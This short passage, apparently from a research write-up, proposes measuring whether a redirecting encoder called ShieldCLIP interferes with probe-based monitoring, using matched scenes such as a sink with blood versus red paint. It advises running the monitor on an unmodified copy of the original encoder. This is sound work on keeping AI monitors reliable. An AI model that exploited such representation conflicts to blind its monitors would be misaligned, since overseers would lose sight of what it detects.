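A researcher could measure the conflict directly by training the same attentive probe on the patch vectors of CLIP and of ShieldCLIP, using matched scenes such as a sink with blood and a sink with red paint. Until someone runs this test, an operator who deploys a redirecting encoder should run the monitor on a separate copy of the original encoder.
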